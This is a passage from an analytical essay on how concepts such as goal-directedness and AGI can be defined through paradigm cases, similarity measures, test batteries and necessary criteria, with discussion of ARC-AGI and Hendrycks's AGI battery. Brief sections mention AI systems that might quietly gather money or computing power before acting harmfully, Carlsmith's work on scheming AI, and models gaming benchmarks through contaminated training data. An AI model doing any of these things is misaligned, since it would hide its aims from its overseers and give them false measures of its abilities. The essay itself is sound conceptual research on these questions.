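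A more practical defense of paradigm cases is that the other examples on the list can show which respects matter. Tversky asked 35 students whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When another 35 students had Norway in place of Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Nobody had told the students which respects to compare, but presumably Poland drew attention to politics and Norway to geography. So similarity does depend on context, as Goodman held, but in an orderly way that someone writing a list can use. If the negative examples of goal-directedness include a rock rolling downhill, people will look for whatever the falcon has and the rock lacks, whereas including a thermostat will make them look for something more demanding. Two lists with the same positive examples but different negative ones may therefore define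 different concepts.

*On the similarity of features* objects that people identify features by judging similarity, so similarity can't be built from features. The first table has this problem because it lists both the thermostat and the agent as persistent, which treats switching the boiler back on and rewriting a faulty program as the same sort of thing. Someone who thinks they are only superficially alike would fill in the table differently. The paradigm method can still work if people agree about comparisons between individual features more often than about comparisons between whole systems, but they won't always.

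### Murphy and Medin's objection: theories choose the respects

The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity is too flexible to explain why people group things under one concept, and that people's theories about the world explain much of it. If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully clothed, people may conclude that the guest is drunk. They use a rough theory of how alcohol affects judgement to work out which facts about the guest matter. They don't reach the conclusion by comparing the guest with typical drunk people, since few drunk people jump into swimming pools.

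The history of the term "goal-directed" shows that people can start from much the same cases and pick out different features. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) compares the views of the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Both assumed that, apart from a few problem cases, they knew which natural processes are goal-directed, and both used those processes as data. Mayr concluded that a goal-directed process has an endpoint and follows an evolved program, such as a set of instructions in DNA. Nagel concluded that it has plasticity and persistence, and he added a condition to exclude things like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

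Paradigm cases were still useful in that dispute. Nagel objected to Mayr's theory on the grounds that an evolved program also controls the knee reflex, which doesn't seem goal-directed. This objection works only if people can judge the knee reflex without first accepting either theory. Rival theorists can test their theories against paradigm cases and negative examples. But Murphy and Medin are right that these cases don't determine how to classify new ones. For a system as unfamiliar as a language-model agent, the verdict will depend on which theory is used to choose the relevant features, unless the rival theories give the same answer.

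### Some odd numbers seem odder than others

Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, explain why psychologists took typicality ratings like Rosch and Mervis's as evidence against strict definitions. When people rated how good an example of fruit each item was, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), they gave apples 1.3 and olives 6.2. People are also quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is. If being a fruit only meant meeting certain conditions, every fruit would meet them equally, and it is hard to see why one should be a better example than another.

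In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tested concepts with strict definitions (odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures) alongside fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles. In the first experiment, people rated some members of the strictly defined categories as better examples than others, as they did with the other categories. In the second, they confirmed the membership of better examples faster. In the third, a new group said, when asked directly, that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. Adults also rate 400 as a better even number than 798.

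Graded ratings of examples don't show that a concept lacks a strict definition. If researchers rated a falcon as a better example of a goal-directed system than a thermostat, it wouldn't follow that goal-directedness comes in degrees or that it has no set of necessary and sufficient criteria.

A defender of paradigm cases can reply that wavering over membership is better evidence of a vague concept than variation in typicality ratings. The students in *Natural categories* wavered over whether bookends are furniture, but nobody who understands odd numbers hesitates over whether 57 is odd. Even so, a vague concept can have a definition, because the definition may be equally vague. Laurence and Margolis give the example of "black cat", which we can define as a cat that is black, although some cats are neither clearly black nor clearly grey. With AI, wavering may also have another explanation.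 People know everything relevant about bookends, but they don't know what happens inside a language model.

Armstrong and colleagues discuss a dual theory, which distinguishes a concept from the procedure people use to identify its instances. This suits the paradigm method reasonably well. Comparing a system with the falcon may help people recognise goal-directedness without explaining what it consists of, just as the look and taste of water help people recognise it on Putnam's account. On this view, a high similarity score is a reason to investigate a system further, but it doesn't settle whether the concept applies.

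### Start from humans, or from the systems one fears?

Adam Shimi and Richard Ngo, who have both worked on AI safety, debated online where the study of goal-directedness should begin. Shimi distinguished a forward approach, which he favoured, from a backward one. In the forward approach, researchers start with intuitions about what goal-directedness is and try to make them precise. In the backward approach, they start with the AI systems that people fear and ask which property makes those systems dangerous.

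Ngo asked whose goal-directedness these intuitions were about. He argued that researchers will probably miss important ideas if the intuitions are only about humans, and that the forward approach is hardly different from the backward one if they are about extreme cases such as superintelligences. Shimi answered that researchers should first find the core concept, which is close to human goal-directedness, and then adapt it to AI safety. He cited the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who works this way on knowledge and causation. Halpern will adapt a core idea to suit a problem even if the result looks odd compared with ordinary usage.

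Ngo doubted that there is any fundamental definition to find. He thought agency, like tables or democracy, is best treated as a "nebulous cluster of traits". Researchers should choose the traits that serve their purpose best, study how these affect one another, and then break each trait down in the same way. He described his own approach in four steps:

1. It is possible to build general AI systems that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves something like agency.
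2. These systems have certain kinds of thinking in common. They make long-term plans, for instance, and pursue subgoals that help with almost any final goal.
3. Researchers can look for the traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the systems' abilities.
4. They can then try to design training that prevents some of those traits.

Shimi accepted much of this and dropped the distinction between forward and backward. He still thought that researchers were stuck at the third step, and that the way past it was to find a core concept and adapt it.

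The contrast model lacks a reason to prefer some weights over others, and Ngo's proposal supplies one. If the purpose is to predict danger, detours should weigh a lot, because a system that takes them might gather money or computing power before doing anything that looks harmful. Having a body with needs should weigh very little. This also answers Goodman, since the purpose determines which respects of similarity matter.

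Murphy and Medin's objection still applies to the cluster, because its traits are selected by a theory of what makes AI dangerous, and that theory could be wrong. If the most harmful systems turned out to make no long-term plans, they would count as safe under a cluster that emphasised long-term planning. Ordinary paradigm cases, such as the falcon, offer some protection against this because they weren't chosen to fit a theory about AI.

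The two also disagreed about whether traits should describe what a system does or how it thinks. Ngo's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searches through possible games and picks moves that do well in many of them. One of its components, the value network, plays Go very well without any search. A list of traits that covered only quality of play would make the network and the full program nearly identical, and adding search to the list would separate them. Shimi had thought it misguided to define goal-directedness by a system's internal structure. He later thought he might have misread Ngo, who also described a system's thinking fairly abstractly, but he still expected behaviour alone to reveal a good deal.

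### Clean and messy goal-directedness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness in *Scheming AIs*, which complicates the use of humans as the paradigm. A system is cleanly goal-directed if its thinking divides neatly into a goal and an engine that pursues goals, so that the same engine would pursue a different goal if the goal were replaced. It is messily goal-directed if its pursuit of a goal comes from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, each of which responds to particular situations. The goals of a messy system are hard to separate from its beliefs and abilities. Carlsmith says he is not fully clear about the distinction and treats it as a spectrum.

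He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way through an unfamiliar task, and often succeed at the first attempt. But they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar, and experienced traders rely on instincts that would fail them in another market. In one of his examples, Bob, who cares deeply about animals, takes a job on a factory farm to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply loves the work. They are equally strong and intelligent, but Bob's values and abilities aren't separate parts, so Fred will probably do the job better because Bob's compassion gets in the way.

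Carlsmith expects AI systems around human level, and even somewhat above it, to remain messy to some extent. Varied environments favour explicit reasoning, but rules of thumb are quicker and often better on a narrow range of tasks. Messy systems can still be dangerous, as humans can. Carlsmith also worries that discussions of AI risk rely too heavily on one very clean kind of agent, the expected-utility maximiser, which always chooses the action with the best average result on a fixed scale of value.

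If humans are in the middle of the spectrum of goal-directedness, similarity to humans can't measure how goal-directed a system is. An ideal maximiser would never act on impulse, and most people would call it more goal-directed than any human. In the contrast model, its freedom from impulse is a distinctive feature, which lowers its similarity score. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, differs from humans in the other direction, since it adapts well within the game but is brittle in other ways. The two systems could get the same similarity score despite differing from humans in opposite directions.

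### What humans as the paradigm do to unfamiliar minds

A human has all six features in the worked example, since people also take on goals that others describe to them. If we replace the falcon with a human and weight the features equally, the thermostat scores 1, the missile 2.25 and the agent 3.5. The agent overtakes the missile, although neither machine has changed. The choice of paradigm can also decide whether a feature counts for or against a system. Giving the instruction feature a weight of 4 cut the agent's similarity to the falcon from 2 to 0.5, but it raises the agent's similarity to the human from 3.5 to 6.5.

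Philosophers had a version of this dispute before language models existed. Okasha describes an "intentional view", on which the paradigm of goal-directedness is an intelligent agent consciously pursuing a goal. Andrew Woodfield defended such a view and extended the concept to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed, even though nothing in the tadpole's genes usefully resembles a desire. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole, but adds that it may still be defensible to see some anthropomorphism in the goals that biologists attribute to living things. The tadpole's "goal" would then partly reflect how people think about it.

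If we judge goal-directedness by similarity to humans, we are therefore likely to underrate systems that reach their outcomes by unfamiliar means. We may also overrate language models, because they learn from human writing and can talk fluently about having goals. These similarities to people may have little to do with whether the models pursue anything.

The answer could also depend on whether people are asked about similarities or differences. Tversky found that 67% of one group thought West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70% of another group thought they were more *different* from each other. People knew more about the two Germanies, so they could think of more shared features and also more distinctive ones. People may likewise know enough about language models to judge them very similar to humans or very different from them, depending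 on which question they are asked.

A partial remedy is to use several paradigm cases. One form of Tversky's typicality measure averages an item's similarity to all the members of a category. The thermostat's average similarity to the falcon and the human is about 1.1, the missile's is 2.4 and the agent's is 2.75. With more examples, the peculiarities of any one would matter less. But averaging can't remove the effect of a feature that all the examples share. Every animal has a body with needs, so a list made up only of animals can't show whether those needs are part of being goal-directed or just part of being an animal.

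## How does a battery of tests define a concept?

A test battery gives every system the same tests and uses a pass rule, such as "all five" or "any three of five", to turn the results into a verdict. This seems to avoid the problems of choosing a paradigm case and weighing its features. But "this battery defines goal-directedness" can mean either that being goal-directed is nothing more than passing the tests, or that a system is goal-directed or not regardless of whether anyone tests it, and the tests are good evidence of which. A writer who doesn't specify the meaning can easily assert one claim and defend the other.

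### Are the tests the meaning or the evidence?

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. We can measure a field by laying a rod along it repeatedly, but astronomers must work out the distance to a star from angles and the behaviour of light. Bridgman concluded that these are strictly two concepts and should have two names, even if the results agree wherever surveyors can use both methods. This view, called operationalism, had a good motive. Einstein had shown that physicists didn't know what they meant by calling two distant events simultaneous until they specified how to check, and Bridgman wanted to avoid more surprises like that.

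If a battery of tests defines a concept, changing a test changes the concept. Suppose "goal-directed" means passing tests A to E, and someone replaces E with a test that is harder to game. The new battery defines a different concept with the same name. Nobody can call it a better test of goal-directedness, because the definition leaves nothing else for either battery to measure. Under this definition, a system that passes because its training data included the answers still counts as goal-directed. And if two laboratories' batteries give opposite results for the same system, the laboratories disagree only about what the word means.

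Researchers don't treat their tests this way, since they call some tests better than others and sometimes discover that a test was faulty. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how a test can be faulty. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists can't observe a property like anxiety directly, so they need a theory of how it relates to other things. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for instance, scores should go up before surgery. If they don't, the questionnaire, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. On this view, replacing a test doesn't change the concept, because both tests are attempts to measure the same thing.

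### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to identify the person. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with this "imitation game". He allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would play badly, so losing the game doesn't prove that a machine can't think. This allowance separates his view from operationalism, which it otherwise resembles. Nguyen (2026) objects in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the result depends heavily on the judge's subjective interpretation.

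The philosopher Ned Block argued that passing the Turing test does not prove intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who store in a machine every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

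Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge made 20 remarks and had only 1,000 sensible choices for each, the machine would need replies for 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ different conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. The machine still refutes the imitation game as a definition of intelligence, because even an impractical counterexample refutes a claim about what intelligence *is*. It does much less damage to the game as evidence of intelligence. Any machine that people could build would have to produce its replies from something far smaller than a complete list, and it is hard to see how it could do so for an hour without some ability to generalise.

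Short tests are more vulnerable to memorisation. A large language model can easily store the answers to a few thousand fixed questions, so passing by memorisation is a practical risk for many batteries.

### Choosing a pass rule

Suppose a battery has five tests, and that 90% of the systems that have the property pass each test, as do 30% of the systems that lack it. Suppose also that the tests are independent within each group, so if we already know whether a system has the property, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on another.

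The chance that a genuine case passes all five tests is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance that another system does is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. For "any three", we add the chances of passing exactly three, four and five tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so the sum for a genuine case is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or 99%. The same sum for the other systems is 16%. The last column of the table assumes that one in ten of the systems tested is genuine.

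| Pass rule | Genuine cases admitted | Others admitted | Share of admitted systems that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Any four | 92% | 3% | 77% |
| Any three | 99% | 16% | 40% |
| Any two | over 99.9% | 47% | 19% |

Psychiatrists who diagnose by counting symptoms use rules such as "any three of these five symptoms". The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, "any four" does the least harm overall. If it does fifty times as much, "any three" is better, and if a false alarm does ten times as much harm as a missed case, "all five" is. An operationalist would say that these rules define different concepts, while someone who accepts construct validity would say that they are different ways of detecting one property and that the choice between them is practical.

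### When the tests are correlated

Real tests are seldom independent, since a single trick may work on all of them. Suppose that half the systems in each group pass either all five tests or none, with 90% of the genuine cases and 30% of the others in that half passing. For the other half, the tests are independent as before. The correlation between any two tests within a group is then 0.5. "All five" now admits 75% of genuine cases and 15% of the others, while "any three" admits 95% and 23%, so the strict rule has lost most of its advantage.

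Even a weak correlation between the tests makes the battery much less reliable. If all five tests give the same result for a tenth of the systems and are independent for the rest, the "all five" rule admits 3.2% of the systems that lack the property, about thirteen times as many as when the tests are fully independent. If the tests are perfectly correlated, every rule admits 90% of the systems that have the property and 30% of those that lack it, so four of the tests are redundant.

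This applies to correlation *within* each group. In a mixed population, tests of the same property ought to be correlated, because the genuine cases do better on all of them. In an even mixture of genuine cases and others, any two of the five independent tests would have a correlation of 0.375. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor general intelligence, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated the general intelligence of machines largely without using this literature.

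But a correlation between tests doesn't show what they have in common. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) cites two studies in which AI systems' capabilities correlated highly with the computing power used to train them. Five tests that seem to confirm one another may therefore mostly be measuring that computing power.

### Where the pass rates come from

To find out that 90% of genuine cases pass a test, researchers have to give it to paradigm cases, which are systems they already accept as genuine. They also have to give it to negative examples, which are systems they already accept as lacking the property, to find out that 30% of the others pass.

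Estimating how often a test passes systems that lack the property takes many negative examples. If 20 such systems all fail the test, the true false-positive rate could still be 14%, since at that rate all 20 would fail about one time in twenty. The examples also need to be similar to the systems the battery is meant for. If no thermostat passes a test of goal-directedness, we still don't know how often a language model without goals would pass, and there is no agreed set of language models without goals to try it on.

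Statisticians can sometimes estimate pass rates without agreed cases by looking for two hidden groups that would explain the pattern of results. This technique, latent class analysis, usually assumes that the tests are independent within each group. It also leaves the groups unnamed. Somebody has to recognise some members of the group with the higher pass rates as goal-directed before concluding that the group is goal-directed and not just better trained.

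A battery can eventually overrule some of its original examples. Cronbach and Meehl point out that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Once other evidence supported the test, a high score could count against a teacher's judgement that a child was stupid. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because they roughly matched what felt hot or cold, and later trusted them over their own sensations because the readings fitted into simple laws and eventually into a theory of heat. A good theory can justify such corrections, but world models and goal-directedness don't have a theory of that quality yet. Until they do, a battery that contradicts many paradigm cases is probably wrong.

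### A battery for general intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They begin with a paradigm case, calling humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", and then build a battery of tests from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. The battery covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

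| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

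The tasks are often simple. For example, to check whether a model makes up facts when retrieving information, an examiner might ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. As of August 2026, the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% result is a year old and does not estimate how current models would score.

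The battery's designers, Hendrycks and colleagues, had to decide which parts of the paradigm case mattered. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the battery with a list of sixteen broad human abilities and notes that it omits six physical or sensory ones. The designers left out abilities such as movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the body. Someone who thinks intelligence grows out of handling physical things would have included them.

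The scoring rule matters too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strong abilities hide weak ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero because neither can store long-term memories. If a model instead had to get at least half marks on any five abilities, GPT-5 would pass and GPT-4, which does so on only two, would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings are reasonable. They also warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

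"A Definition of AGI" does not define AGI by any fixed set of questions. It says that solving a particular dataset is usually necessary for an ability but not sufficient, and that examiners should use the best tests available at the time. It also warns of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to cover for the lack of another. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may keep a huge amount of text in its working memory. This concern makes sense only if having an ability means more than scoring well on tests.

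Tests designed for people also may not measure the same things in machines. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a century of human testing shows that examiners can apply the tests consistently, but not that the scores mean the same thing for an AI system. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in general, because these abilities go together in people. We can't assume that they also go together in a language model. Researchers also used humans as the negative examples when they validated the tests.

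Many well-educated adults, the paradigm case, would presumably score below 100% on the battery. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% describes someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything tested, not merely someone with a college degree. If adults who score lower are still generally intelligent, then general intelligence doesn't require a score of 100%, whatever its merits as a target for AI.

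### Opposite verdicts on the same claim

Aguilera Briones compared several ways of measuring AGI by applying each to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim's wording is a reconstruction of an argument common between 2023 and 2025, and the verdicts on it depend on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the measure counts | Verdict on the claim |
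|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if people accept the tasks as broad enough |
| Ability to replace human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale of depth and breadth (DeepMind's "Levels of AGI") | "Emerging", a level below "Competent" |
| Match with the full human profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks (the ARC-AGI tests) | No |

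The performance measure and the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues both compare the system with a well-educated adult. They give opposite verdicts because the performance measure requires the system to beat the adult only on many tasks, while the battery requires it to match the adult on every ability. Aguilera Briones says that three of the best-known measures estimate "three quantities" rather than one. Bridgman would have wanted a separate name for each. One researcher chose the definitions, grouped them and judged the claim, so other people might reach different verdicts in places. But the difference between "many tasks" and "every ability" doesn't depend on who judges.

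A dispute of this kind broke out in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that the model probably marked the start of AGI, which the company has long defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). On the same day, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and declines to call the model AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

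One response to conflicting measures is to keep them all. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) recommend this for concepts such as fairness, which they regard as family-resemblance concepts in Wittgenstein's sense. Each measure captures one cluster of the resemblances, so dropping any of them loses part of the concept. Some measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible. An algorithm can't satisfy three of the most common ones at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rates. The measures of AGI conflict less deeply, because a single system could pass all of them. Reporting every result works well for research, but when a regulator or a contract requires a yes or a no, someone must still choose a pass rule.

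### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, puzzles that people find fairly easy and that a system can't solve by recalling facts. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, form a model of how the game behaves, and plan. Humans could solve every game, but as of March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

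TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It did so on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. In September, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% on the adapted setup and 62.7% on the standard one.

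In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score on the standard one. TNW also admits that it repeated a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% Sol scored on the standard setup.

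An operationalist would say that these are two tests, and so two concepts. ARC Prize comes close to this view when it describes the setups as ways to answer two different questions, how models compare under identical minimal conditions and how well a model does with the memory features designed for it. But we can also ask which setup better measures the ability to learn a new game. People don't forget their reasoning after each move, so the adapted setup seems closer to the conditions the human players had. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup.

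Scores have also risen sharply on older versions of the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. The designers made ARC-AGI-2 harder in response, and the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. So one of the two "no" verdicts in Aguilera Briones's comparison relied on a score that is now badly out of date.

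The human results show why a pass mark needs paradigm cases. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, so humans can solve them all in that sense, but the average individual scored only 60%. If the pass mark for general intelligence were 85%, the average person would fail.

### Does a pass show the property, or call for a new test?

Suppose 90% of systems with a property pass a test, and 30% of systems without it also pass. A pass then triples the odds that a system has the property. If one system in ten has it, a pass raises the probability from 10% to 25%. If developers then train their systems for the test, and 80% of systems without the property learn to pass, a pass raises the probability only to about 11%. The concept and the questions have not changed, but the test now barely separates the two groups, and the pass rates that researchers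 estimated earlier no longer apply.

A system may pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues say that test questions sometimes get into the training data because companies want better numbers, and they advise examiners to rephrase the questions or use similar ones. A system may also learn a shortcut. Nguyen mentions image classifiers that recognised cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach because they were partly detecting the grass. Nguyen connects such failures with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

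Training for a test doesn't always invalidate it, since practice can also produce the ability being tested. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built specially for the competition from a freely available language model. It scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. It didn't train on the test games. While playing, it tried short sequences of actions and saved the rules it had confirmed or ruled out in files for later use, which is real learning of a sort. But Frieder attributes the scores to many separate design and training choices, which people made with these two tests in mind. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of how the system would cope with an unfamiliar kind of task that nobody had prepared it for.

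There is evidence about GPT-6 Astra beyond its score. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions they needed. With the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, so it is unlikely to have succeeded by blind trial and error. Its notes, written in a shorthand it had made up, tracked the objects in each game and the rules for how they interacted. A construct-validity argument depends on this kind of agreement between different kinds of evidence. Here, the agreement supports the claim that Astra can learn small games with fixed rules. It gives weaker support to claims about open-ended situations, which the games don't contain.

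People often accuse the designers of a new test of moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair if the designers had promised to accept a pass on the old test as sufficient. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it can replace the test without breaking its word. But a test is evidence for someone only if a pass makes them more confident that the system qualifies. Before the launch, ARC Prize also predicted that the number of actions needed would continue to distinguish humans from AI, even on games both could solve. Astra proved that prediction wrong. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, and is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

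## What can criteria settle when meeting them all is not enough?

ARC Prize announced that a perfect score on its new test would not prove AGI, but left open whether a poor score would count against a system. Meeting a necessary criterion likewise doesn't prove that a system qualifies, but failing it rules the system out.

Criteria that every prime number meets can show that a number is not prime. For example, if *n* is an odd prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. The number 9 fails because 2⁸ is 256, which leaves a remainder of 4, so we know 9 is not prime without finding its factors. But the composite numbers 341 (11 × 31), 561 and 645 also meet this criterion. A second criterion, that the digits of a prime above 3 never add up to a multiple of 3, excludes 561 and 645 but not 341. Further criteria can exclude more numbers, but meeting them all doesn't establish that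 a number is prime until someone proves that only primes do. Mathematicians have such proofs for primes, but nobody has one for goal-directedness.

Meeting every known criterion therefore doesn't settle whether a system qualifies, though it can still be evidence that it does. For example, the only numbers below 1,000 that meet the remainder criterion are 167 primes and three other numbers, so a number in that range that meets it is very probably prime. We know this only because we have another way to identify primes.

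### Must a goal-directed system plan?

Outside mathematics, people usually test a proposed necessary criterion by looking for a paradigm case that doesn't meet it. A single undisputed case can refute the criterion, as long as people are surer that the case counts than that the criterion is necessary.

The criterion "a goal-directed system must plan" requires a goal-directed system to compare several courses of action by their predicted results. A driver who works out a detour easily meets this criterion, but a hunting falcon may not. In the last seconds of a dive, it may just keep turning towards its prey without comparing alternatives. If so, the dive is goal-directed behaviour without planning, which counts against the criterion.

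Someone who wants to keep planning as a criterion for goal-directedness could claim that falcons plan during a dive, which biologists could investigate. They could instead deny that the dive is goal-directed, but they would then give up one of the clearest cases of goal-directed behaviour. They could also broaden "planning" to include steering towards a target, but then a heat-seeking missile would count as planning too, and the criterion would exclude very little.

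Another option is to restrict the criterion to a narrower concept, roughly as psychologists do when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit. They treat habits as automatic, quick and inflexible, and goal-directed behaviour as deliberate, slow and adaptable. Their concept requires deliberation by definition, but planning looks like a poor necessary criterion for goal-directedness in the ordinary sense.

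A criterion can also survive this kind of test just because the paradigm cases are too alike. All the agreed examples of conscious beings are animals, so nobody can point to one that isn't alive. In 2026, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is. A stricter version of their view, that only living things can be conscious, would exclude all such systems without testing any of them.

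Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, objects to a definition of intelligence so broad that it covers anything a system does. Under that definition, any ability researchers could measure in an AI system counts as intelligence, and so never as evidence of consciousness. Fleming thinks experiments should decide whether abilities such as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, depend on biological details. Even if they do, engineers might be able to reproduce those details in silicon.

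The paradigm cases can't settle whether consciousness requires biology. They are all living animals, but all known animals also descend from a common ancestor, and few people would make that a requirement for consciousness. The case for requiring biology has to come from a theory of what living bodies contribute, and Seth, Block and Tononi appeal to such theories.

### Failing a test without lacking the property

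Even if planning were necessary, researchers would need a test to detect it, and a system that can plan could still fail that test. A language model might fail to find its way through a maze because it misread the map.

Suppose half the systems tested can plan, and 70% of those that can't plan fail the test. The table shows the probability that a system that fails the test can plan.

| Share of planners that the test misses | Chance that a system that fails can plan |
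|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 36% |

Only the first test comes close to ruling out any system. Requiring a system to pass several tests makes wrongful exclusion more likely, because each test can fail systems that have the property. Anyone who wants to use a necessary criterion to exclude systems should therefore choose a lenient test, present it in several formats and allow repeated attempts. More systems without the property will pass, but that matters less here, because passing isn't enough to show that a system has the property.

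### An agreed core and a map of the rest

Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, proposes a way to define disputed concepts without sufficient criteria. His method, "essential analysis", gives each concept an "essence", the features everyone agrees are necessary, and a "definitional space", which maps the features still in dispute. Philosophers call this kind of definition neoclassical. Rosenbloom, a computer scientist, offers it as a useful way to define scientific terms, not as a theory of how people think.

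He usually starts from rival definitions of a concept instead of examples of it. One of his cases is the long argument over whether minds need symbols. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that they do. Their symbols can combine into expressions, the expressions can refer to other things, and some expressions refer to procedures the system can carry out. Researchers who favour neural networks rely on numbers and play down all three features.

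Rosenbloom reduces the essence of a symbol to an atom or placeholder. He treats the three features, along with having numbers attached, as optional. If each of these four is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, which cover both traditional symbolic programs and neural networks. Researchers can then ask which features a mind needs, and in which of its parts. Rosenbloom thinks neural networks already have some of the traditional features. For instance, they combine nodes into vectors.

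Intelligence was harder, because the existing definitions turned out not to be about the same thing. Rosenbloom distinguishes three kinds:

- *Immediate intelligence* concerns only the present situation, and its essence is rationality.
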